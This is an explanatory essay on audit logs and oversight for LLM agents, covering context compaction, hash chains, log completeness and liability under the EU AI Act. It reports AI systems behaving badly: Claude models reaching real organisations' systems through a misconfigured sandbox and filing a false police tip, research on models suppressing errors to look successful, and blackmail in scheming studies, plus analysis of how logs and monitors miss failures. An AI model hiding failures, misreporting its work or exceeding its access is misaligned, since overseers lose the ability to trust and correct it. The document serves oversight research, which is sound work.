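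*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of how an organisation selects, adapts, approves and deploys a model. This record would help the investigator identify B's model version and who approved it, but it doesn't cover the individual calls an agent makes.

### An archive of previews

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses for coding agents, then tested one truncation limit on 12 tasks. In that test, the harness cut tool results at 30,000 bytes instead of its usual 100,000. Costs did not clearly change, and an August version of the paper cited this as evidence that truncation didn't explain the cost differences between harnesses.

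That conclusion holds only if the lower limit cut something, and the archive couldn't show whether it had. It held an append-only log of every run but stored each tool result as a preview of at most 2,000 characters. Arjmandi checked 7,989 stored results, and none was longer than 2,000 characters. A 2,000-character preview could have come from a result of 3,000 characters or 300,000. The September revision calls the test inconclusive, partly for this reason, and recommends that such experiments log the original length of every tool result and whether the limit applied.

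Those two entries take up almost no space, but they show only that text was missing. To find out what the agent missed, an investigator needs that text, which the kernel-trace researchers had in their transcripts.

### Encrypted summaries

A developer who uses OpenAI's compaction service can save the summary it returns but can't read it, because the service encrypts it. The new context may also contain readable earlier items that the service kept unchanged. After automatic compaction, the service repeats the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format in a separate readable item. But if the developer gave the model extra tools during the conversation, automatic compaction puts their definitions in the encrypted item with the summary.

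The developer can keep later requests small by leaving out everything before the latest compaction item, and can still store the dropped items elsewhere. OpenAI also offers a separate compaction call that takes the full context and returns a shorter one, so the developer has both. Developers can use compaction while telling OpenAI not to store their responses, so OpenAI may not have a copy.

With careful storage, a developer can show that the hold went into the compaction and which encrypted item came out, but not whether the hold survived inside that item. To test this, an investigator could send the saved context back to the model with an open question, such as "What is the current status of the release?" If the model mentions the hold, and nothing else in the saved context does, the encrypted item almost certainly contained it. An answer that doesn't mention the hold is weaker evidence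 that it was lost, because the model may have overlooked it. The test works only while OpenAI still accepts the old item and offers the same model.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs for a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They write the verdict as:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its circumstances, ν indicates whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection of the record. Each part requires a different property of the system.

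| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the log needs in the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The publish command, with its arguments and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | Under what circumstances? | Any retries, approvals and handoffs that preceded it |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle whether the action complied? | Every fact that the rule about holds depends on |
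| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the user through the agents to the publishing tool |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

A system can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth. For example, a log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data it returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct the action.

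Nian and colleagues also prove that a single missing field can make a policy question undecidable. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a policy π, and let L be the log. If some field in F is missing from every recorded step that could help decide π, then:

π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the log supports neither "complied" nor "violated". For example, checking the rule "B must not publish while its context contains a hold" requires a record of both the publish command and the contents of B's context. A log that records only tool calls can't show whether B complied, however many calls it contains.

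The proof is easy, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, but it is useful in practice. A developer can list the questions an investigator is likely to ask, work out which log fields each one requires, and check that they are there. This check matters because the framework focuses on actions, such as tool calls, approvals and delegation, and doesn't specifically require the model's input. A log can therefore look strong on all five dimensions and still not show what the agent knew.

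### The cost of recording and the limits of recovery

To show that such records are practical, Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of them. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay.

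The 8.3 milliseconds cover only tool calls. Aegis records each tool's name, arguments and output, the time and the policy decision, but not the context from which the model made the request. It is also more reliable at recording which agent made the call than at recording the chain of agents that delegated the work. Saving full model inputs requires storing far more text, although a harness could write it to disk while the model is working.

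Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when ordinary logs are missing. Their method uses a secret key to slightly change the probabilities with which a model chooses its words, leaving a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a document. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, its attribution rate was 22 to 24 per cent, while the comparison methods reached at most 4 per cent.

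This could help with a report that has passed through several agents and lost its metadata. It wouldn't answer the investigator's question, because it identifies who wrote a text, not what the writer had in its context. The developer also has to install it before the logs go missing. The researchers built both Aegis and the recovery method themselves, and they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

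### A minimal record for one model call

The harness needs to save a record each time it calls the model so that people can answer questions about an agent's context. The table lists the proposed contents of each record. In the example, the harness compacts the history after the 60th call to B's model, and the model requests publication on the 88th.

| Field | What to store | For B's 88th call |
|---|---|---|
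| Input | The exact text sent, or references from which to rebuild it, with a fingerprint of the whole | System message, tool definitions, summary and later messages |
| Origins | Who or what wrote each part, and which stored item it came from | The summarising model wrote the summary |
| Tool results | Length produced, length delivered, the rule for cutting, and whether it applied | 48,000 characters produced, 8,000 delivered |
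| Compaction | The text before and after, and the model and prompt that produced the summary | Calls 1 to 60 became a 400-word summary |
| Versions | The harness, its settings, the model requested and the model that answered | The versions in use at the time of the call |
| Order | Start time, parent agent and brief, and the messages that had arrived | A's hold arrived before call 41 |
| Output | The full reply, including tool requests that the harness refused | The publish command |

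Several of these fields come from existing proposals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to preserve the raw history and record which policy produced each shortened version. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposed log format, has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, which can differ if a service redirects a request. The record could use vector clocks to track the order of events among several agents.

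Storing every input in full would be wasteful, because each prompt mostly repeats the previous one. Suppose each of n calls adds d tokens to the history. Saving every input in full takes:

d + 2d + … + nd = dn(n + 1)/2 tokens

If each of n calls adds d tokens, saving each addition once takes dn tokens, plus a short list of what the harness added, cut or replaced before each call. For 200 calls that add 500 tokens each, the additions take 100,000 tokens, compared with about 10 million for saving the full context at every call.

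The record also needs a hash of the complete input. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. An investigator can rebuild the input from its parts, calculate its hash and compare it with the stored one. If they match, the rebuilt text is the one the harness recorded. The hash can also confirm a copy of the input that survives somewhere else, but it can't restore a lost text.

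Agent software already does some of this. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) describes a system in which the model chooses a range of events to replace with a summary, and the software archives the originals under a tag. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for supplying documents to agents, records the address and version of each document an agent retrieves. This record takes little space, but it's useful only while someone keeps that version of the document.

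The origins field needs to link every label in the context to a stored item. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank where agents justified their actions by citing labels such as "in-3". When the log didn't include the table matching labels to records, the model Claude Sonnet still named the cited source in 26 of the 28 cases that needed the table. In 22 of those cases its answer was correct, but the evidence it had received didn't support it. An investigator who relied on such answers would be presenting guesses as findings.

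### Where to capture the input

The safest place to copy the input is where it enters the model. *MOLT* (2026), a framework for training agents, does this with a server that records the exact tokens at each call. After compaction, a continuous transcript would pair the agent's actions with a context the model never had, so *MOLT* compares every new prompt with the ones it has recorded. An investigator who reads only the chat history would also pair actions with the wrong context.

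When a developer uses a commercial model, the harness can save the exact request, but the provider may clear or compact parts of it afterwards. The record should then include whatever the service reports about those changes. If the service reports nothing, the record should state that the final input is unknown.

The model may also be affected by something other than the exact text it receives. Servers often keep calculations from earlier text in a cache so they don't have to repeat them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which a harness abandoned part of a task and removed it from the request, but the server kept the related cache. In 25 of 63 audited cases, this leftover state changed a decision it should no longer have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that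 keep a session's state after the harness abandons part of a task. They recommend recording the cache's identifier, or noting that the provider doesn't disclose it.

They also tested a record that covers eight kinds of transfer, including tool results, compaction, memory writes and delegation. They created 240 runs and injected a fault, such as a lost instruction or a reused approval, into half of them.

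| Type of log | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard trace of model and tool calls | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Full transfer record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full record traced only 48.3 per cent of the faults to the right step without the links between pieces of text and their sources, and 83.3 per cent without the comparison of text before and after compaction. The records averaged 524 bytes, and the median time for the basic checks was less than 0.1 milliseconds.

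Shah and Kathrotia injected the kinds of fault that their record was designed to expose, so their 98.3 per cent result doesn't predict performance on real incidents. The poor result for tool calls is more likely to generalise, because no analysis can find a dropped instruction that the log never recorded.

### Answering the investigator's question

The investigator starts with the call that returned the publish command, rebuilds its input, checks the hash and looks for the hold. If the hold isn't there, the earlier records show where it was lost.

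| What the records show | What follows |
|---|---|
| The hold is in the input of call 88 | B's model received the hold and requested publication anyway |
| It is in the inputs of calls 41 to 60 but not in the summary or any later input | Compaction removed it |
| It reached the harness but is in none of the inputs | The harness cut it or didn't pass it on |
| It never reached the harness | The message was lost, late or never sent |
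| Nobody can rebuild the input of call 88 | The question is undecidable, and the missing field should be named |

A person has to read the surrounding text to decide whether the restriction was still clear, because searching for the words "on hold" isn't enough. A summary can preserve the restriction in other words, or it can include "hold resolved", which contains the word "hold" but means the restriction was lifted.

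The investigator also has to identify which call led to the action. If B wrote a script at call 30 that published the release automatically an hour later, the relevant context is the one from call 30, before the hold arrived. The investigator then has to check whether B had the hold in a later call and could still have stopped the script. The log must also record each call's start time, because a message that arrives while the model is generating its reply isn't part of that call's input.

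In the inbox incident, the same record would have shown whether Yue's messages telling the agent to stop reached the model. If they did, the record would not have shown why the model continued. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' actions, draws a related distinction between information that influenced an action and evidence that justified it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

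### Hash chains and signatures

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the incident. Many designs use a hash chain for this. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, each entry has a hash that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes entry 5, its hash and the hashes of all later entries no longer match. But someone who controls the storage could change the entry and recalculate the hashes from there on. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit records, notes that preventing this requires a copy of the latest hash in an outside store that nobody can overwrite.

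A digital signature adds a code to a log entry that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed the entry and that it hasn't changed since. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

Neither method can show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to Aider's log and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

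Logs can have such gaps even when no one has falsified them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

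### Completeness needs a second writer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a log written only by the audited party can't establish its own completeness. Suppose a firm claims that its agent sent only approved emails. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log with valid signatures, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. "True" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "false" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only sound answer is "undecidable".

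In their worked example, a firm's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The mail server, which another team runs, lists four from the same account. The server's record reveals the discrepancy, but explaining it takes further evidence, because the agent may have sent the extra email without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, every channel has its own sequence numbers, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This works only for channels the system monitors. Fei and colleagues number and authenticate each user message when it arrives, and their check fails if a later copy of the conversation lacks one, such as a cancellation. Numbering messages between agents in a similar way would show that A's hold had disappeared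 from B's records.

The most useful second record of what a model had in its context comes from a program that sits between the harness and the model and saves all traffic. Dai and colleagues ran such a program and compared its ledger with the harness's own records. Using rules they had fixed beforehand, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also discovered the missing tool calls in SWE-agent this way.

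Such arrangements are rare. Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that the systems in their survey seldom reported any protection against tampering. Even *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system built to make agents' logs tamper-evident, states that it doesn't try to guarantee completeness.

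How complete the record must be depends on what the investigator is trying to show. One authentic input containing the hold is enough to show that B's model received it. To show that the hold was absent when B published, the investigator needs the full input to the model call that led to publication, and evidence that this was the right call. To show that B never received the hold, the investigator needs every earlier input and some assurance that none is missing.

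### Privacy, secrets and deletion

Text takes relatively little storage. At about four characters per token, a history of 800,000 tokens takes roughly 3 megabytes if the harness saves each part once. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded transfers adds about half a megabyte of audit records. A company with a million such runs a day would still accumulate half a terabyte of those records daily. Agents that work from screenshots need much more storage, hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

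A log's contents are usually a bigger problem than its size. An agent's context may include customers' messages, medical details, passwords and confidential code, and a full log copies all of it to another place it could leak from. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the privacy law principle that organisations should keep only the personal data they need. They suggest selective recording and redaction but don't establish which methods preserve enough evidence.

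*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entry contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events, so an investigator could read B's 88th call without receiving the rest of the log.

The harness can replace secrets such as passwords with a label before it saves the text, but the redacted text will no longer match the hash of the original input. If the harness also stores a separate hash for each part of the input, the investigator can still verify every part except the one with the secret.

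Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, stores the encrypted contents separately. The chain includes the decision and a hash of the contents. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents and adds an entry to record the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and the log still proves that a decision took place, but nobody can read what information the agent had.

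The remaining hash can reveal the original text if that text was short and predictable, such as a yes or no answer, because anyone can hash the likely answers and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can calculate.

A reasonable compromise is to keep lengths, versions, hashes and the order of events for a long time, and full inputs for less time. When an agent deletes data, pays money or publishes something, the harness could keep the full inputs for longer, including the earlier ones that led to the action. Shah and Kathrotia add that if part of a conversation goes into an agent's permanent memory, the original should last as long as the memory. Otherwise the agent may act on a note whose source nobody can check. Legal duties to keep logs may set a minimum period, and privacy law may require some contents to be deleted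 earlier.

Like compaction, any such schedule decides what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter.

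## What can an overseer conclude from a partial record?

Few logs contain everything an investigator would want, so an agent's overseer, whether a person, a monitoring program or another agent, has to draw conclusions from an incomplete record. A log that shows no errors is often weaker evidence of a successful run than it looks, though overseers commonly infer success from it.

### What a missing error line is worth

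Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's runs fail, and 60 per cent of those failures leave no error line in the record, perhaps because the harness cut the tool result that contained it. Suppose also that successful runs never produce an error line. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 succeed and 60 fail without leaving an error line, so a run without one still has a 60 in 960, or 6.25 per cent, chance of having failed.

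If f is the share of runs that fail and m is the share of failures that leave no error line, then:

P(failed | no error line) = fm / (fm + 1 − f)

An overseer who thinks the log is complete takes m to be zero and puts the chance of failure at zero, but the clean log has only lowered it from 10 per cent to 6.25 per cent. Across 20 independent runs with no error line, the chance of at least one failure is 72 per cent, and this overseer would still put it at zero.

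The overseer can't work out m from the log, because the log omits the failures that need counting. The overseer can estimate m by checking the real outcomes of a sample of runs or by injecting known faults. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with injected faults, a log of tool calls showed nothing wrong in 220 runs, but 100 of those runs contained a fault.

A single value for m can also mislead. A crash may almost always leave an error line, while deleting the wrong records may leave none. A clean log can therefore be good evidence against a crash but no evidence against a wrong deletion.

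### Training on what evaluators can see

Training can increase m by favouring behaviour whose failures don't show. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare pairs of runs and choose the better one. Software uses these choices to estimate how much the evaluators value each outcome, and training adjusts the model to score well on that estimate. The standard method assumes that the evaluators see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when they see only part of it.

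In one model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened in each run and chooses the run with the higher expected value under that belief, with some random error. The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the software has unlimited comparisons to learn from.

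Let T be the average true value of an agent's runs and L the average value they appear to have to the evaluator. Let O be the average overestimate across the runs and U the average underestimate. Then:

L = T + O − U

Training selects the behaviour that looks best to the overseer, although the developer wants the behaviour that is best. If no behaviour is best on both measures, the selected behaviour looks better than the best one but is worse. The overseer must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best one. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", because the agent's work looks better than it is. They call reduced underestimation "overjustification", because the agent gives up real value to make its work visible. Both can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

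In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it with normal logging, or install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation produces the same log either way, but a failed one leaves an error message only under normal logging. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the evaluator considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, the evaluator rates a log that doesn't mention CUDA above one that shows an error, and training then favours suppressing errors.

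More suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and normal logging shows nothing when the installation succeeds. The agent can also produce a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator sees no output and suspects that the agent skipped the installation, they will reward the long log. An evaluator who too readily assumes the installation succeeded will reward the agent for skipping it.

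Training might work better if the software accounted for what the evaluator could see and would infer. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator, giving the software an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs.

| Task | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Standard training | Training that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
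| CUDA | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Installs with normal logging | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 90% that the installation succeeded | Skips it | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy | 10% that the installation succeeded | Installs with a long log | Installs with normal logging (best) |

The first attempt failed because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator with or without suppression. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, so the software can't learn that the evaluator objects to suppression. The second attempt has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. In the NumPy task, the choices provide enough information to work out what the evaluator wants.

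Modelling the evaluator's view therefore reliably helps only when the evaluator's choices can distinguish between the outcomes that matter. In that case, small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But people don't form beliefs about the full state of a complex computer system, so even an approximate description of their beliefs would be hard to obtain. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining low-effort partial evaluations with some full ones, which take more effort.

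The theorem compares perfectly trained agents and doesn't predict how often real models behave this way. The experiments used tiny simulated tasks and no language models. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers as evidence from real training, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Denison and colleagues, which found deceptive behaviour when evaluators had partial observations or limited time. Developers now test for related behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, describes evaluating whether GPT-6.2 conceals or misrepresents obstacles that kept it from completing a task. OpenAI cautions that a model may act differently when it recognises a test, so good results are also only partial evidence.

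### The orchestrator as an overseer

Lang and colleagues leave out agents that describe their own results to the evaluator, but orchestrators depend on such descriptions whenever they delegate. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares an orchestrator to an employer who can't watch an employee work. In economics, the principal is the party that delegates work, and the agent is the party that does it. The comparison rests on the claims that subagents have information the orchestrator lacks and that their goals can conflict with the orchestrator's.

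The claim about information has strong support, because subagents work in separate contexts. To be fully informed, the orchestrator would have to process every subagent's tool calls, documents and reasoning steps. If five subagents each fill a context as large as the orchestrator's, the orchestrator can hold at most a fifth of that material at once. A human overseer has a similar problem, because checking the work may take longer than doing it. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology could let orchestrators observe everything. They reply that a model's actions depend in large part on internal calculations that are hard to interpret, and that if observing everything took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

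The evidence for conflicting goals is weaker and comes from other groups' studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025), for example, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results show that models can act against the people they work for in scenarios built to create a conflict, but not that a subagent asked to run tests has a competing goal. Rauba and colleagues describe applying the results to models that supervise other models as forward-looking.

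They also treat missing information as harmless when goals are aligned, because the agents then report truthfully, but a truthful report can still be incomplete. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, the agents had no reason to work against each other, yet one subagent didn't report that a page was blocked. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't assume that a gap in a report is concealment. An experiment could test whether incentives contribute to omissions by keeping the subagent's information and length limit fixed and varying only whether a full report would count against it. If the subagent omitted information more often in that case, incentives would be part of the cause.

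Economists often recommend paying for results when effort is hidden. In the paper's example, a mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds, but the owner can't see whether the miner is working hard. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

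This works because the owner can see the gold. An orchestrator often learns the result only from the subagent's own message. If it rewards the subagent for reporting "tests pass", it rewards the appearance of success, as in Lang and colleagues' model, so it has to check at least some results itself.

### Records that nobody has read

An unread record gives an overseer no more evidence than a missing one, although someone can still read it later. To notice a failure, an overseer must have a record of it, examine that record and recognise what it shows. If logs capture 90 per cent of failures, and a monitor examines half of the logs and recognises 80 per cent of the failures in them, the overseer notices only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of all failures.

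Anthropic discovered several incidents from 2026 only when it went back through its transcripts. In some cybersecurity tests, the instructions said that the Claude models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three such incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

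Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much better evidence than the first review provided, but its strength still depends on how many incidents the search would miss. Finding the four known incidents again is a limited test of that, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

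Anthropic and the Philadelphia police both had a record of the false tip, but neither noticed it for over two months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information about a case. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, but were unaware of the incident until Anthropic contacted them.

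A monitor that read the transcript in July might still have found nothing wrong if it only compared the model's actions with its instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Even with the transcript, an overseer has to interpret the model's purpose. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view.

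The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which states that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. This statement doesn't cover any cases that haven't been found.

Reading a log afterwards can't prevent an action on a live website. Anthropic has turned off internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during tests. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs and alerts a person.

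Overseers also need to know whether their monitors are working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had previously missed, and that this worsened its rating of one chemical and biological risk. If a classifier isn't checking something, a lack of alarms about it isn't evidence of safety.

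### Reviewing a company's account of its records

Outside reviewers often have to rely on a company's description of what it found. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for METR using only the report's internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They could assess the evidence in the report but couldn't search the underlying transcripts for what it left out, much like an orchestrator that has only a subagent's final message.

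Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

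An argument from limited capabilities can hold up even when monitoring is poor, because limited capabilities keep the failure rate, f, small in the formula for the missing error line. If one run in 1,000 fails and 60 per cent of failures leave no trace, the chance that a run with a clean log failed is 0.06 per cent. If f rises to 10 per cent as models become more capable, that chance rises to 6.25 per cent, even though the log looks the same to the overseer.

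Readers of such a review also need to know what the company could remove from it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't show whether more access would have changed the October findings. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly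 on the redacted material. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, as they do when a truncated tool result carries a notice.

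## Who is responsible when an agent acts without information it once had?

Suppose a company uses a team of agents to process job applications. A recruiter tells the orchestrator, "Don't reject anyone until I confirm." The harness later compacts the orchestrator's history, and the summary leaves out the instruction. The orchestrator then tells a subagent to finish the batch, and the subagent sends rejections to 60 applicants, including several the recruiter wanted to interview.

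A causal explanation traces how this happened. Legal liability determines who has to compensate the applicants or pay a penalty. A duty to keep evidence determines who must be able to show what happened, and a company can breach it even if its agents made no mistake.

The rejections wouldn't have gone out if the summary had kept the rule, if the brief had repeated it, or if the email tool had required the recruiter's approval. Different people controlled each of these, so identifying the causes isn't enough to determine who is liable. Courts commonly also consider who could have foreseen the harm and who could reasonably have prevented it.

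### One lost instruction, five parties

In this example, the recruiter is the user and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. One company developed the harness and another provides the model. The orchestrator is a program and can't be liable, so the last row of the table covers whoever operates it. One company can have several of these roles.

| Party | Could they foresee the loss? | Could they prevent the loss or the harm? | Could they prove what happened? |
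|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only if someone told them about compaction | By repeating the rule or saving it in an instruction file | They have the chat, which includes the rule but not the model's later inputs |
| Deployer | Yes, if the documentation describes compaction | By requiring approval before rejections go out | Only with the logs the harness provides |
| Harness developer | Yes, because they chose when and how to compact | By storing the rule separately and reinserting it | Yes, if the harness saves every input |
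| Model provider | In general, but not for this task | By training models to keep rules in summaries | Only for requests they received and stored |
| Orchestrator's operator | Yes, if they review the briefs | By requiring every brief to state what the subagent must not do | Yes, if they link the records of both agents |

The loss is now easier to foresee. Chen and Wang and colleagues measured in 2026 how often summaries drop standing instructions, so a harness developer can hardly claim not to have expected it. But a recruiter who types into an ordinary chat window may never have heard of compaction.

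A model provider that also runs the compaction service is in much the same position as the harness developer. If the service encrypts its summaries, the provider may be the only company that can read what a summary kept.

The US judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test for prevention in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a lost rule spoils one batch of applications in 1,000 and fixing that batch costs €20,000, so P × L is €20 per batch. Reinserting a rule the way Chen did costs well under a cent per model call, and a recruiter might need a minute to approve a batch. With these invented figures, both the harness developer and the employer should have taken precautions. A real case would need an estimate of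 P, and the harness developer is best placed to collect the data for it.

Ojewale and colleagues note that no single organisation controls a language model's whole lifecycle, and that failures often appear where one company's component meets another's. The lost instruction fits this pattern. The model may have written the summary its prompt specified, the harness may have compacted the context on schedule, and the employer may have followed the manual. If so, each company can show that its own part worked as designed.

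### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 has strict rules for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The recruitment agents would probably qualify as high-risk, but an agent that sorts a private inbox, as in the OpenClaw incident, probably wouldn't. The Act's definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

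The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers in the financial sector keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

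The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic did not find one of its January security incidents until August, and by then a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the transcript.

Each company also only has to keep the logs it controls. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes this as a shared obligation, but if the harness runs on its developer's servers, the employer may control little more than the chat history. Both companies could comply with the retention rules and still have no way to match their records.

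### Does the log have to include the model's input?

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act don't expressly require anyone to keep the exact text a model received. Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Even there, the log need only include the input data that led to a match, the times of use, the database and the people who verified the result.

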